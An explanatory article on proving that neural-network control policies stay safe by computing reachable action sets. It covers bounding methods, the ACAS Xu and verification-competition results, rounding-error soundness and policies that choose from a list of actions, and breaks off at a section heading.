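# Compositional verification of learned control policies with reachable action sets

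## Learned controllers and the idea of splitting the safety proof

A learned control policy is a neural network that takes the state of a system as input, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and outputs an action, such as an acceleration. Compositional verification splits the proof that a system under such a policy stays safe into two parts. The first part analyzes the network alone to find every action it could output in some region of states. The second part checks that none of these actions can make the rest of the system unsafe.

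In control engineering, the plant is the vehicle, robot or process being controlled, along with its surroundings. The policy (or controller) and the plant form a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the policy reads next. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the plant as a function f that gives the next state from the current state x and the action u. When a policy π chooses the action, the closed loop is a single map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Real plants don't follow such a map exactly, so Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, add a bounded disturbance, which gives each state a set of possible successors instead of one.

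This work combines two older fields, neural network verification and reachability analysis. Neural network verification began largely in computer vision and machine learning (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*), where a typical question was whether small changes to an image could change the label a network assigns. Reachability analysis comes from the study of dynamical systems and computes where a system can go from a given set of starting states. Researchers extended it to continuous motion in the 1990s, and the first tools able to handle nontrivial dynamics followed in the early 2000s.

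The combination now has its own yearly tool comparison. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmark problems, including adaptive cruise control, an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend, a simplified car, and a cart steadied by a rotating weight. The networks are small; the cruise controller, for example, has five layers of 20 neurons. Researchers have also applied related methods to antibiotic dosing and camera-guided robot arms.

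### A loop with two neurons

A very small closed loop is enough to show how the method works and where it loses precision. The state x is one number, say the position of a cart on a track, and it starts somewhere in the interval [−1, 1]. The plant shifts the cart by half the action:

x′ = x + 0.5u,

where x′ is the next state. The policy is

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many of the networks in this literature are stacks of layers that multiply their inputs by weights, add constants and apply ReLU to each result. The policy here has only two ReLUs. The first term is zero when x is positive and the second is zero when x is negative. In both cases the other term equals −x, so the policy equals −x everywhere. At x = 0.8 it outputs −0.8, and the cart moves to 0.4.

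The question is whether x can ever leave [−1, 1]. Substituting −x for the policy answers it here, but nobody can rewrite a network of a thousand neurons that way, so a verification tool has to work from the weights and ReLUs. The example is useful because a reader can check the tool's calculations by hand.

### One decision or a whole trajectory

Here, a safety property requires that the closed loop never enter a set of unsafe states. It applies to trajectories, the sequences of states and actions over time, whereas much of network verification concerns only a rule on a single decision.

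Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish rules about single decisions from properties of whole trajectories, using the example of a robot that reads distance sensors and moves forward, left or right. A single-decision rule might be that the network never picks "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor noise within some bound. A tool can check this from the network alone. The trajectory property is that no sequence of moves from any permitted start ends in a collision, and checking it also requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings respond. A policy can satisfy the rule and still violate the property, since small errors that pass every local check may accumulate over a long run.

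A real example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes near. Its table of rules took up too much space, so an early prototype compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into a set of neural networks. Those networks became a common benchmark for verification researchers, who mostly proved rules of the form "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, command a turn". Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead checked whether the aircraft could collide. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, their search found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system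 turned it back. Proofs about single advisories do not rule out such outcomes, because they depend on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them.

A trajectory property also needs a time span. With a finite horizon, the claim covers a fixed number of steps. In the cruise-control benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the lead car brakes suddenly and the following car must keep a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The controller makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds, so the claim covers 50 decisions and does not extend beyond them.

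For unlimited time the standard device is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no single step can leave. If every state in the set is also safe, the loop is safe forever: it starts inside, and no step takes it out. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state this as three conditions:

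- every starting state lies in the invariant;
- if a state lies in the invariant, so does every possible next state;
- every state in the invariant is safe.

The second condition is usually the hard one. In the two-neuron loop, the natural candidate is [−1, 1] itself, which makes the first and third conditions trivial. We then only need to check whether every x in [−1, 1] leads to an x′ in [−1, 1] after a single step.

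### What testing leaves open

The obvious way to look for failures is to run the system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers simulation methods that treat the system as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Searching for a run that ends badly is called falsification. Industry relies heavily on sampling because it copes with large systems, according to *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), but sampling gives no formal guarantee.

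This is because the states form a continuum. The interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many points, and a million safe runs cover only a million of them. Those runs don't limit what the policy does between tested states. Its output can change steeply there, or jump from one advisory to another if it chooses from a list.

Bak and Tran tested ACAS Xu by simulating 1.5 million random encounters and repeating this 100 times. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 collisions. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average fell to 0.07 per batch, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. In those collisions, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but Bak and Tran's analysis found a collision at 964. Testing this second setting with 1.5 million runs would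 very probably have found no collisions, even though the system was unsafe under ideal conditions.

Random sampling can support a claim about the probability of failure, but proving that failure is impossible requires an argument that covers every state in a region at once. White-box analysis makes this feasible for the policy because it uses the network's weights and structure, which determine the output for every input, not just the tested ones.

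### Sets of actions and sets of states

The central object is the reachable action set. For a region X of states, it is

A(X) = {π(x) : x in X},

all the actions the policy can output when its input ranges over X. Mathematicians know it as the image of X under π. If X is the stretch of track from 0.5 to 1, the two-neuron policy has A(X) = [−1, −0.5].

The reachable state set, by contrast, contains all the states the closed loop can be in after a given number of steps, and it depends on the plant as well as the policy. If the cart were heavier and moved by 0.25u instead of 0.5u, the reachable states would change but A(X) would not. Because A(X) does not depend on the plant, we can study the network on its own and bring in the plant afterwards.

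Exact sets usually require too much computation for a network of realistic size, so tools compute an enclosure, or over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains the exact one and may be larger. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a camera-guided robot arm, first defines the exact set of network outputs and then a simpler geometric shape that provably contains it. The usual closed-loop check, as described in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), applies the same idea to states by pushing an enclosure of the reachable states forward in time and testing whether it touches the unsafe set.

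An enclosure contains the whole true set, so if everything in the enclosure is harmless, everything in the true set is too. A method built this way is sound, which means that it never declares an unsafe system safe, given its assumptions. These assumptions include the plant model, and a proof based on the wrong equations gives little assurance about the real system. Sound methods are often incomplete, meaning that they cannot prove every property that holds. When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states or actions that never occur. Everett points out that this problem grows over time in a closed loop, because overestimating the set of actions at one step enlarges the set of states computed for the next.

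### One formula for everything

Given a solver and enough patience, one might skip the division. Write the network, the plant and the property as a single formula and ask whether it always holds. For an inductive invariant, Zhou and Tripakis write it as

(IndInv ∧ Next_NNC ∧ Next_ENV) ⟹ IndInv′.

If the state lies in the invariant, the action is the one the network computes, and the next state is one the plant allows, then the next state also lies in the invariant.

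The network makes this formula hard to solve. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through, and a solver may have to consider combinations of these cases. Two layers of 56 neurons each allow up to 2^112 combinations. Solvers discard most of these without checking them individually, but Everett notes that the exact problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially.

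Zhou and Tripakis timed the undivided check on a policy that steers an object through a two-dimensional maze. With two layers of 32 neurons, the general-purpose solver Z3 took 52 seconds. With 56 neurons per layer it took 20 minutes, and with 64 it exceeded the one-hour limit. When the plant included random variation in how far the object moved, Z3 exceeded the limit even with 56. Specialised network verifiers did not help because they accepted only separate constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, whereas the maze's equation of motion adds inputs and outputs together.

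Tools have improved since 2023, and joint analysis is now an option. Li and colleagues show how to put policy and plant into one computation graph and bound the whole graph on graphics processors, and *Closing the Loop* pursues a joint analysis that tracks how states and actions vary together across time steps. But Akinwande and colleagues call scalability the central obstacle, and write that solvers cannot yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous machines use. They say that analysing the network separately scales better to large networks but requires connecting two different kinds of set.

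### The proof in two steps

The division itself is simple. Choose a region X of states and a set A of actions.

1. Prove that A(X) lies inside A, so that every action the network can take in X belongs to A.
2. Prove that from every state in X, the plant stays safe under every action in A.

Every action the network takes in X belongs to A, and the second step has shown that all actions in A are safe. The second step does not use the network's weights, so its difficulty does not depend on the number of neurons. Someone who retrains the policy needs to repeat only the first proof, provided that the new actions still fall inside A.

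On the maze, Zhou and Tripakis used a network verifier for the first step and Z3 for the second, linked by a condition they call a bridge predicate. Every case finished in under six seconds, including networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons. For one network, the result was that the proposed invariant did not hold. The maze is a toy problem, and the speed-up could be much smaller on a plant with eight or ten state variables, but the hour-long timeouts had come from the network, which the split removed from Z3's formula.

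Over a finite horizon, the two steps alternate. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the controller's output over the current set of states, moves that set through the plant's equations with the action held constant for one control interval, and repeats both steps from the new set.

A drug-dosing study shows the same split in a setting with no time limit. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys when its concentration in the blood gets too high. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) train a network to choose each dose, and require that whenever the concentration is below the limit, the next dose raises it by no more than the amount remaining before the limit. A network verifier checks that the network obeys this single-dose rule. A separate proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq, shows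 that any policy obeying the rule keeps the total concentration under the limit for any number of doses, as long as each dose has time to reach its peak before the next. The guarantee holds for a simplified model that treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, and a real patient may depart from it.

Splitting the proof loses the link between each state and the action the policy takes there, as the two-neuron loop shows. When X = [−1, 1], the policy's actions over X also fill [−1, 1], and the second step has to consider every state together with every action. It must allow for a cart at x = 1 that receives the action u = 1, although the real policy would output −1 there. If the check fails on such a pair, the counterexample is spurious, meaning that the apparent violation uses an action the policy would never take in that state. Everett points out this kind of looseness in some early closed-loop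 methods, which assumed that the network could output its extreme values at every state.

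## Computing the set of possible actions from the network's weights

The first step of the split proof needs a set that provably contains A(X), the actions the policy can take in a region X. Tools usually compute this set one layer at a time. They start from a simple description of X, such as a range for each state variable, and compute a set that contains every possible output of the first layer. That set becomes the input to the second layer, and so on, and the set computed for the last layer contains A(X).

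Each layer of a ReLU network computes z = Wx + b, where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b the constants, and then applies ReLU to each entry of z. Suppose the entry for one neuron ranges over [L, U]. If L is at least 0, ReLU changes nothing, and if U is at most 0, the output is always 0. A range that crosses zero is harder to handle, because the neuron is on for some states in X and off for others. The graph of ReLU over that range has a kink at zero, so a simple shape that encloses the graph also includes points that are not on it.

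The two-neuron policy has one such layer. Its neurons receive z₁ = −x and z₂ = x and output h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂), and the action is u = h₁ − h₂. When X = [−1, 1], z₁ and z₂ each take both negative and positive values. The exact action is u = −x.

### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. If the input box has centre c and half-width r, both vectors, then after the affine step the centre is Wc + b and the half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU then turns each neuron's interval [L, U] into [max(0, L), max(0, U)].

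In the example, z₁ and z₂ both range over [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both range over [0, 1]. The smallest possible h₁ − h₂ is 0 − 1 and the largest is 1 − 0. Interval arithmetic therefore gives u ∈ [−1, 1], which is the exact range.

That is partly luck, because interval arithmetic allows any value of h₁ to occur with any value of h₂, and here the extreme combinations do occur, such as h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1 at x = 1. The policy ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 2) outputs −1 at every state in the same region, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for its first term and [1, 3] for its second, and so [−3, 1] for the action.

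Errors like this can grow quickly with depth. Suppose each layer rotates a two-dimensional input by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box that contains the rotated box is √2 times as wide, so after ten layers the computed box is 32 times too wide, even though rotation doesn't change size. Everett puts interval propagation at the fast and conservative end of a trade-off between computing time and tightness.

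### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of the form

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₘgₘ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the fixed vectors gᵢ are the generators. An affine step replaces c with Wc + b and each gᵢ with Wgᵢ. This step is exact, so the ten rotations cause no error. The gain comes from sharing the variables eᵢ, which makes two neurons that depend on the same eᵢ vary together.

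For a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, the rule is

h = λz + μ + μ·e_new, where λ = U/(U − L) and μ = −UL/(2(U − L)).

This comes from the graph of ReLU between z = L and z = U, which fits between two parallel lines of slope λ. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower one passes through the origin. The line halfway between them is λz + μ, and the graph is never more than μ above or below it. The new variable e_new, also between −1 and 1, stands for the unknown position within this band.

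In the example L = −1 and U = 1, so λ = 1/2 and μ = 1/4. The state itself is x = e₁. The rule gives

h₁ = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4,
h₂ = x/2 + 1/4 + e₃/4,
u = h₁ − h₂ = −x + e₂/4 − e₃/4.

The action is therefore −x plus an error of at most 0.5. This gives u a range of [−1.5, 1.5], which is wider than the interval result of [−1, 1]. But the zonotope also records that u is close to −x, while the interval doesn't relate actions to states. This relation will matter when we add the plant, because the next state depends on both x and u.

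We can also intersect the two enclosures. Each contains every true state-action pair, so their intersection does too, and the policy satisfies both |u| ≤ 1 and |u + x| ≤ 0.5.

The error depends on the region. On X = [−0.1, 1] the same calculation gives −x with an error of at most 0.09, and on [0.5, 1], where neither neuron crosses zero, it gives −x exactly. Everett notes that, in general, such approximations get looser as the input set grows, which is why many tools split X into smaller regions when the first attempt fails.

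CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French institute CEA-List, are two current tools built on zonotopes. Their developers describe them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report of the field's annual contest. CORA processes many zonotopes at once on a graphics processor.

### Linear relaxation with backward substitution

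A linear relaxation encloses a function between two linear functions, one below it and one above it, that hold over a whole box of inputs. An affine step is already linear, so both bounds equal Wx + b. For a ReLU that crosses zero, the bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the same as for the zonotope. The lower one always passes through the origin, but its slope is free.

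CROWN, a method from 2018, combines these bounds by working backwards. It starts with the action written in terms of the last layer of neurons and replaces each neuron with one of its two lines. For a lower bound on u, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its upper line. The result is an expression in the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the replacement until only the state is left. In the two-neuron policy one round is enough:

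u = h₁ − h₂ ≥ αz₁ − (z₂ + 1)/2 = −(α + 1/2)x − 1/2.

With α = 0 this becomes u ≥ −x/2 − 1/2. A linear function over a box is smallest at the corner where each variable with a positive coefficient is at its lower end and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its upper end, so finding the minimum takes no search. Here that corner is x = 1, where the bound is −1. By symmetry the upper bound is −x/2 + 1/2, whose highest value is 1. Linear relaxation therefore finds the exact range [−1, 1] and still keeps the action's dependence on the state, though with the wrong slope. With α = 1/2 the bounds are −x − 1/2 and −x + 1/2, which form the same band as the zonotope, and the range widens to [−1.5, 1.5] again.

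The best α thus depends on what we want to bound. A refinement, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is sound even if the tuning stops early or finds poor slopes.

The upper line depends on L and U, the ends of the neuron's input range, so CROWN must find them before the replacement can start. In the first layer they come directly from X. For each deeper layer, CROWN runs a separate backward pass that treats the layer's neurons as outputs, and these passes take most of the computing time. A box around several actions, such as steering and braking, requires two final bounds per action.

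The auto_LiRPA library automates the procedure. Li and colleagues explain that it represents a function as a computation graph whose nodes are simple operations such as addition, multiplication or ReLU. Each type of node has its own linear relaxation, and the library chains these together, so users can bound any expression built from supported operations, not only a standard network. The α,β-CROWN verifier uses auto_LiRPA to compute bounds and adds a systematic search that splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

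### Star sets

A star set, like a zonotope, consists of a centre plus combinations of fixed vectors, but the coefficients can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities instead of each lying between −1 and 1. An affine step changes the centre and the vectors as before and leaves the inequalities unchanged.

A ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive can be encoded exactly or approximately. The approximate encoding introduces a new variable h with the constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L). These define a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between L and U. In the example, this produces a four-sided region in the plane of x and u, with corners at (−1, 1), (0, 0.5), (1, −1) and (0, −0.5). The region is exact at both ends of X and off by up to 0.5 in the middle. It equals the intersection of the CROWN bounds for α = 0 and α = 1.

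The exact option splits the star into two pieces, one where z ≥ 0 and one where z ≤ 0, and the neuron is linear on each. In the example, splitting at x = 0 for the first neuron also makes the second linear on each piece, because x no longer changes sign there, and both pieces give u = −x. With n crossing neurons, though, there can be up to 2ⁿ pieces.

The table compares the results on X = [−1, 1]. The real policy always gives u + x = 0, so the last column measures how much of the action's dependence on the state each enclosure retains.

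| Method | Enclosure | Range of u | Range of u + x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope | −x ± 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | −x/2 ± 0.5 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1/2 | −x ± 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Approximate star | four-sided region | [−1, 1] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Exact star | u = −x | [−1, 1] | 0 |

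Stars are tight, but reading a bound off one requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, while the other shapes need only one short formula. Intervals require by far the least computation. For k layers of n neurons, it grows like kn² and is about the same as running the network twice. Zonotopes can gain a generator at every crossing neuron, and CROWN repeats its backward pass for every layer, so in the worst case the computation for both grows like k²n³. For the ACAS Xu networks, with six layers of 50 neurons, that is still only a few million multiplications.

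In practice, tools combine these methods. NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs a loose approximation, then a tighter one that uses zonotopes to discard easy cases, and uses exact star sets only if neither succeeds.

### Smooth activations, normalisation and attention

The first three methods also work with activation functions other than ReLU. Many policies end in tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps the action between fixed limits. Because tanh is increasing, interval arithmetic only has to evaluate it at L and U. For a zonotope or a linear relaxation, we need two lines that enclose the curve. On [−1, 1], for example, the lines 0.42z ± 0.342 enclose tanh(z). Exact star sets don't work for tanh because they require a piecewise linear network, and tanh can't be divided into finitely many linear pieces.

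Normalisation layers rescale the values passing through a network. Batch normalisation uses constants fixed in training, so during verification it is an affine step and loses no precision. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the current values, which varies over X, so the division must also be enclosed.

Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, is harder to bound because it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. Suppose p is at least p₀ and q is at least q₀. Then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) can't be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound, pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀. Using the upper ends of the ranges gives similar bounds. Each bound is exact only when p or q is at an end of its range, and one attention layer contains many products, along with exponentials and a division.

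Support for these layers varies between tools. auto_LiRPA covers convolutions, recurrent networks, transformers, tanh, sigmoid and trigonometric functions, and PyRAT's zonotopes also handle transformers. Bright, a newer tool from the University of Kent, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Even supported networks can be hard to verify. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses shallow networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and its designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Even so, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tool settled only 125 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each.

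### What current tools can verify

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits, on rented machines of equal cost. A tool settles a property by proving it or by finding an input that violates it. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, notes that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 properties (94 percent) in the main track. Engineers can also run it from MATLAB, and MathWorks gives an example in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

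Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place with 3,108 properties. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it combines zonotopes, star sets and tuned linear relaxations. If a small team can build a verifier this good so quickly, the bounding methods are no longer much of an obstacle to building a competitive verifier.

Most entrants combine bounds with splitting, so their scores don't show how good the bounds are by themselves. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in 2026, is an exception. It searches for violations, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once on the whole region and stops if they fail. The last column of the next table compares its proofs with those of α,β-CROWN.

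| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit, 2026 | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Settled by α,β-CROWN, 2026 | Proofs in 2026, SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 | 54 / 139 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 161 / 418 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 15 min | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 14 / 59 |
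| Image classifier, 7 layers of 250 neurons | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s | 153 of 180 | 152 of 180 | 21 / 25 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 0 / 127 |

The zero in the last row makes plain CROWN look weaker than it is, because the benchmark's designers had removed the properties it could prove. The comparison is fair for the ACAS Xu networks, where a single pass of bounds proves about two fifths of the true properties and splitting proves the rest. When researchers first posed these properties, verifying them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

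The taxiing benchmark is the closest match to this step of the proof. It tests whether the controller's output stays within a linear function of its inputs plus a margin, which is the kind of link between state and action that the zonotope preserved in the example. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 properties.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify; the number of neurons that can cross zero matters more. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of those for the tiny vision transformers. Some of the VGG16 properties allow only a single pixel to vary, so few neurons can cross zero. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network into another that computes the same function but has more neurons that cross zero, which makes the same property harder to prove.

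Control policies tend to be small, which makes them easier to verify, but a safety proof has to cover wide regions of states instead of tiny changes to one image. For example, the networks in the Cersyve benchmark have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, but each property covers a whole bounded state space. SuperSimple proved none of the six true properties, while α,β-CROWN and two other tools proved all six.

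The results of the three families of tools also differ more as networks grow. On ACAS Xu in 2026, the zonotope tool CORA settled 184 properties and the star-set tool nnenum settled 183, nearly matching α,β-CROWN. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, PyRAT proved 88 properties with zonotopes and NNV proved 93 with star sets, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Ladner and colleagues conclude, as the organisers did in 2025, that linear bounds computed on graphics processors and combined with splitting perform best.

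### Rounding errors

The rules above are sound for real numbers, but standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to about seven significant digits. Suppose the true maximum of a policy's output is 1.00000003 and the proof requires it to be at most 1. The nearest 32-bit number is 1, so a tool that rounds to the nearest value would wrongly report that the policy meets this limit.

Larger errors arise when big numbers cancel. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the first addition rounds away the 1. Subtracting the large numbers first gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations therefore affects the result, and different processors can use different orders.

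A tool can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by using outward rounding. After every operation, it rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the computed set still contains the true one. In the example above, the upper bound becomes about 1.0000001, and the tool no longer produces the false proof. PyRAT's developers say it keeps its bounds sound under floating-point arithmetic, but in 2026 they limited this to runs on ordinary processors, which are slower for large networks than the graphics processors that the leading tools use.

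Outward rounding leaves a second gap, because the proof concerns an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the controller in the vehicle also rounds. Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025, when some inputs violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV dropped from the top score to zero because 19 of its claimed proofs now counted as wrong. Rounding may not fully explain the drop, since NNV also has a sampling mode with only probabilistic guarantees.

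The 2026 rules now require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, because a tolerance on the inputs would change the problem and could let one tool correctly prove a property that another correctly refuted. The organisers compute the counterexample's output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which tool is right, because the organisers' computation also rounds.

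Ordinary programming errors can have the same effect. The 2025 contest included SoundnessBench, in which every property is false and the violating inputs are hard to find. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 violations. NeuralSAT claimed to have proved 12 properties and CORA 18, and all 30 claims were wrong. The organisers' long-term solution is to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

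A more immediate safeguard for an action set is to enlarge it before passing it on. If the computed set is [−1, 1] and the second step of the proof allows every action in [−1.01, 1.01], the proof still holds when the rounding errors in the bound and in the running controller add up to at most 0.01. When a neuron adds up n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ times n times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, that limit is 0.006 for one neuron, and later layers can amplify the error. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but the margin has to be calculated from the guaranteed limit for the proof to be valid.

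## Policies that choose from a list, and splitting regions that are too large

Many policies choose from a fixed list of actions, such as forward, left and right, instead of outputting a number such as an acceleration. The network gives each action a score, and the controller takes the action with the best score. The reachable action set A(X) then consists of the actions that score best somewhere in X.

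A tool finds this list by elimination. If it proves that left scores higher than forward at every state in X, the policy never chooses forward there, so the tool removes it. The remaining actions form an enclosure of A(X) that may be larger than A(X) itself, because the tool may fail to eliminate an action that the policy never chooses in X.

### Comparing scores

Suppose a robot faces an obstacle at position x, where −1 is the left edge of the robot's path and 1 is the right edge. Its network has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the highest score wins:

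forward = 2h₁ + 2h₂
left = 3h₁ + h₂ + 0.5
right = h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.5

Take the region X = [0, 1], where the obstacle is on the right. Here h₂ is 0 and h₁ ranges over [0, 1], so the forward score ranges over [0, 2] and the left score over [0.5, 3.5]. These ranges overlap, so they leave open a case where forward scores 2 and left scores 0.5. That case never occurs, because both scores rise with h₁, and forward reaches 2 only when left reaches 3.5. We keep this link by bounding the difference:

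left − forward = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5.

On [0, 1] the difference lies in [0.5, 1.5]. It is always positive, which excludes forward.

A tool has to subtract the scores before it computes bounds. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so the tool can add one more linear layer that outputs the differences between scores. Li and colleagues describe this step for α,β-CROWN. Five actions form ten pairs, and a lower and an upper bound on each difference cover every comparison between two actions.

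On [0.1, 1], left also outscores right by at least 0.2, so left is the only possible action. At x = 0 the two actions tie, and a proof must allow both unless it models how the controller breaks ties.

On the full region [−1, 1], left outscores forward only when x > −0.5, and right does so only when x < 0.5. Forward never has the highest score, but no single action outscores it everywhere, so a tool that compares two actions at a time can't exclude it. Splitting the region at x = 0 solves this, because left outscores forward on [0, 1] and right outscores it on [−1, 0].

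### ACAS Xu

The standard example of such a policy is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose early prototype Bak and Tran showed to be unsafe. As *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes it, the system reads seven quantities: the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" lets the aircraft keep its course, while the other four command a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

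In the prototype, 45 networks replace the original table. Each network covers one of five previous advisories paired with one of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation, so it takes only the other five quantities as input. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and outputs five scores, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

### Rules on single decisions

A rule such as "never go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead" has two parts. The first is a region of inputs, usually a box. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, it contains all distance-sensor readings within some noise limit of a typical reading with an obstacle ahead. The second part is a condition on the scores. For a network whose highest score wins, forward breaks the rule if

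forward ≥ left and forward ≥ right.

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar rule for a water drone near a coastline. The rule requires that turning left never have the highest score when seven inputs lie within given intervals, such as 0.1 to 0.2 for the first.

Verification tools usually read rules in a format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the rule holds if no input fits the description (Ladner and colleagues). This is easy to get backwards, as in the survey, which defines its output set as the unsafe outputs but fills it with the safe ones in its robot example. If the rule requires one particular action, the counterexample is a list of alternatives joined by "or", since any other action breaks the rule. Version 2.0 of the format, released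 in 2026, can also express rules about several networks at once.

The table shows some of the rules that Katz and colleagues checked with their solver, Reluplex.

| Situation and rule | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
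| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

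A violation isn't always an error in the network. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation in the last row was an error, where the network's output differed from the original table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

### Splitting the region

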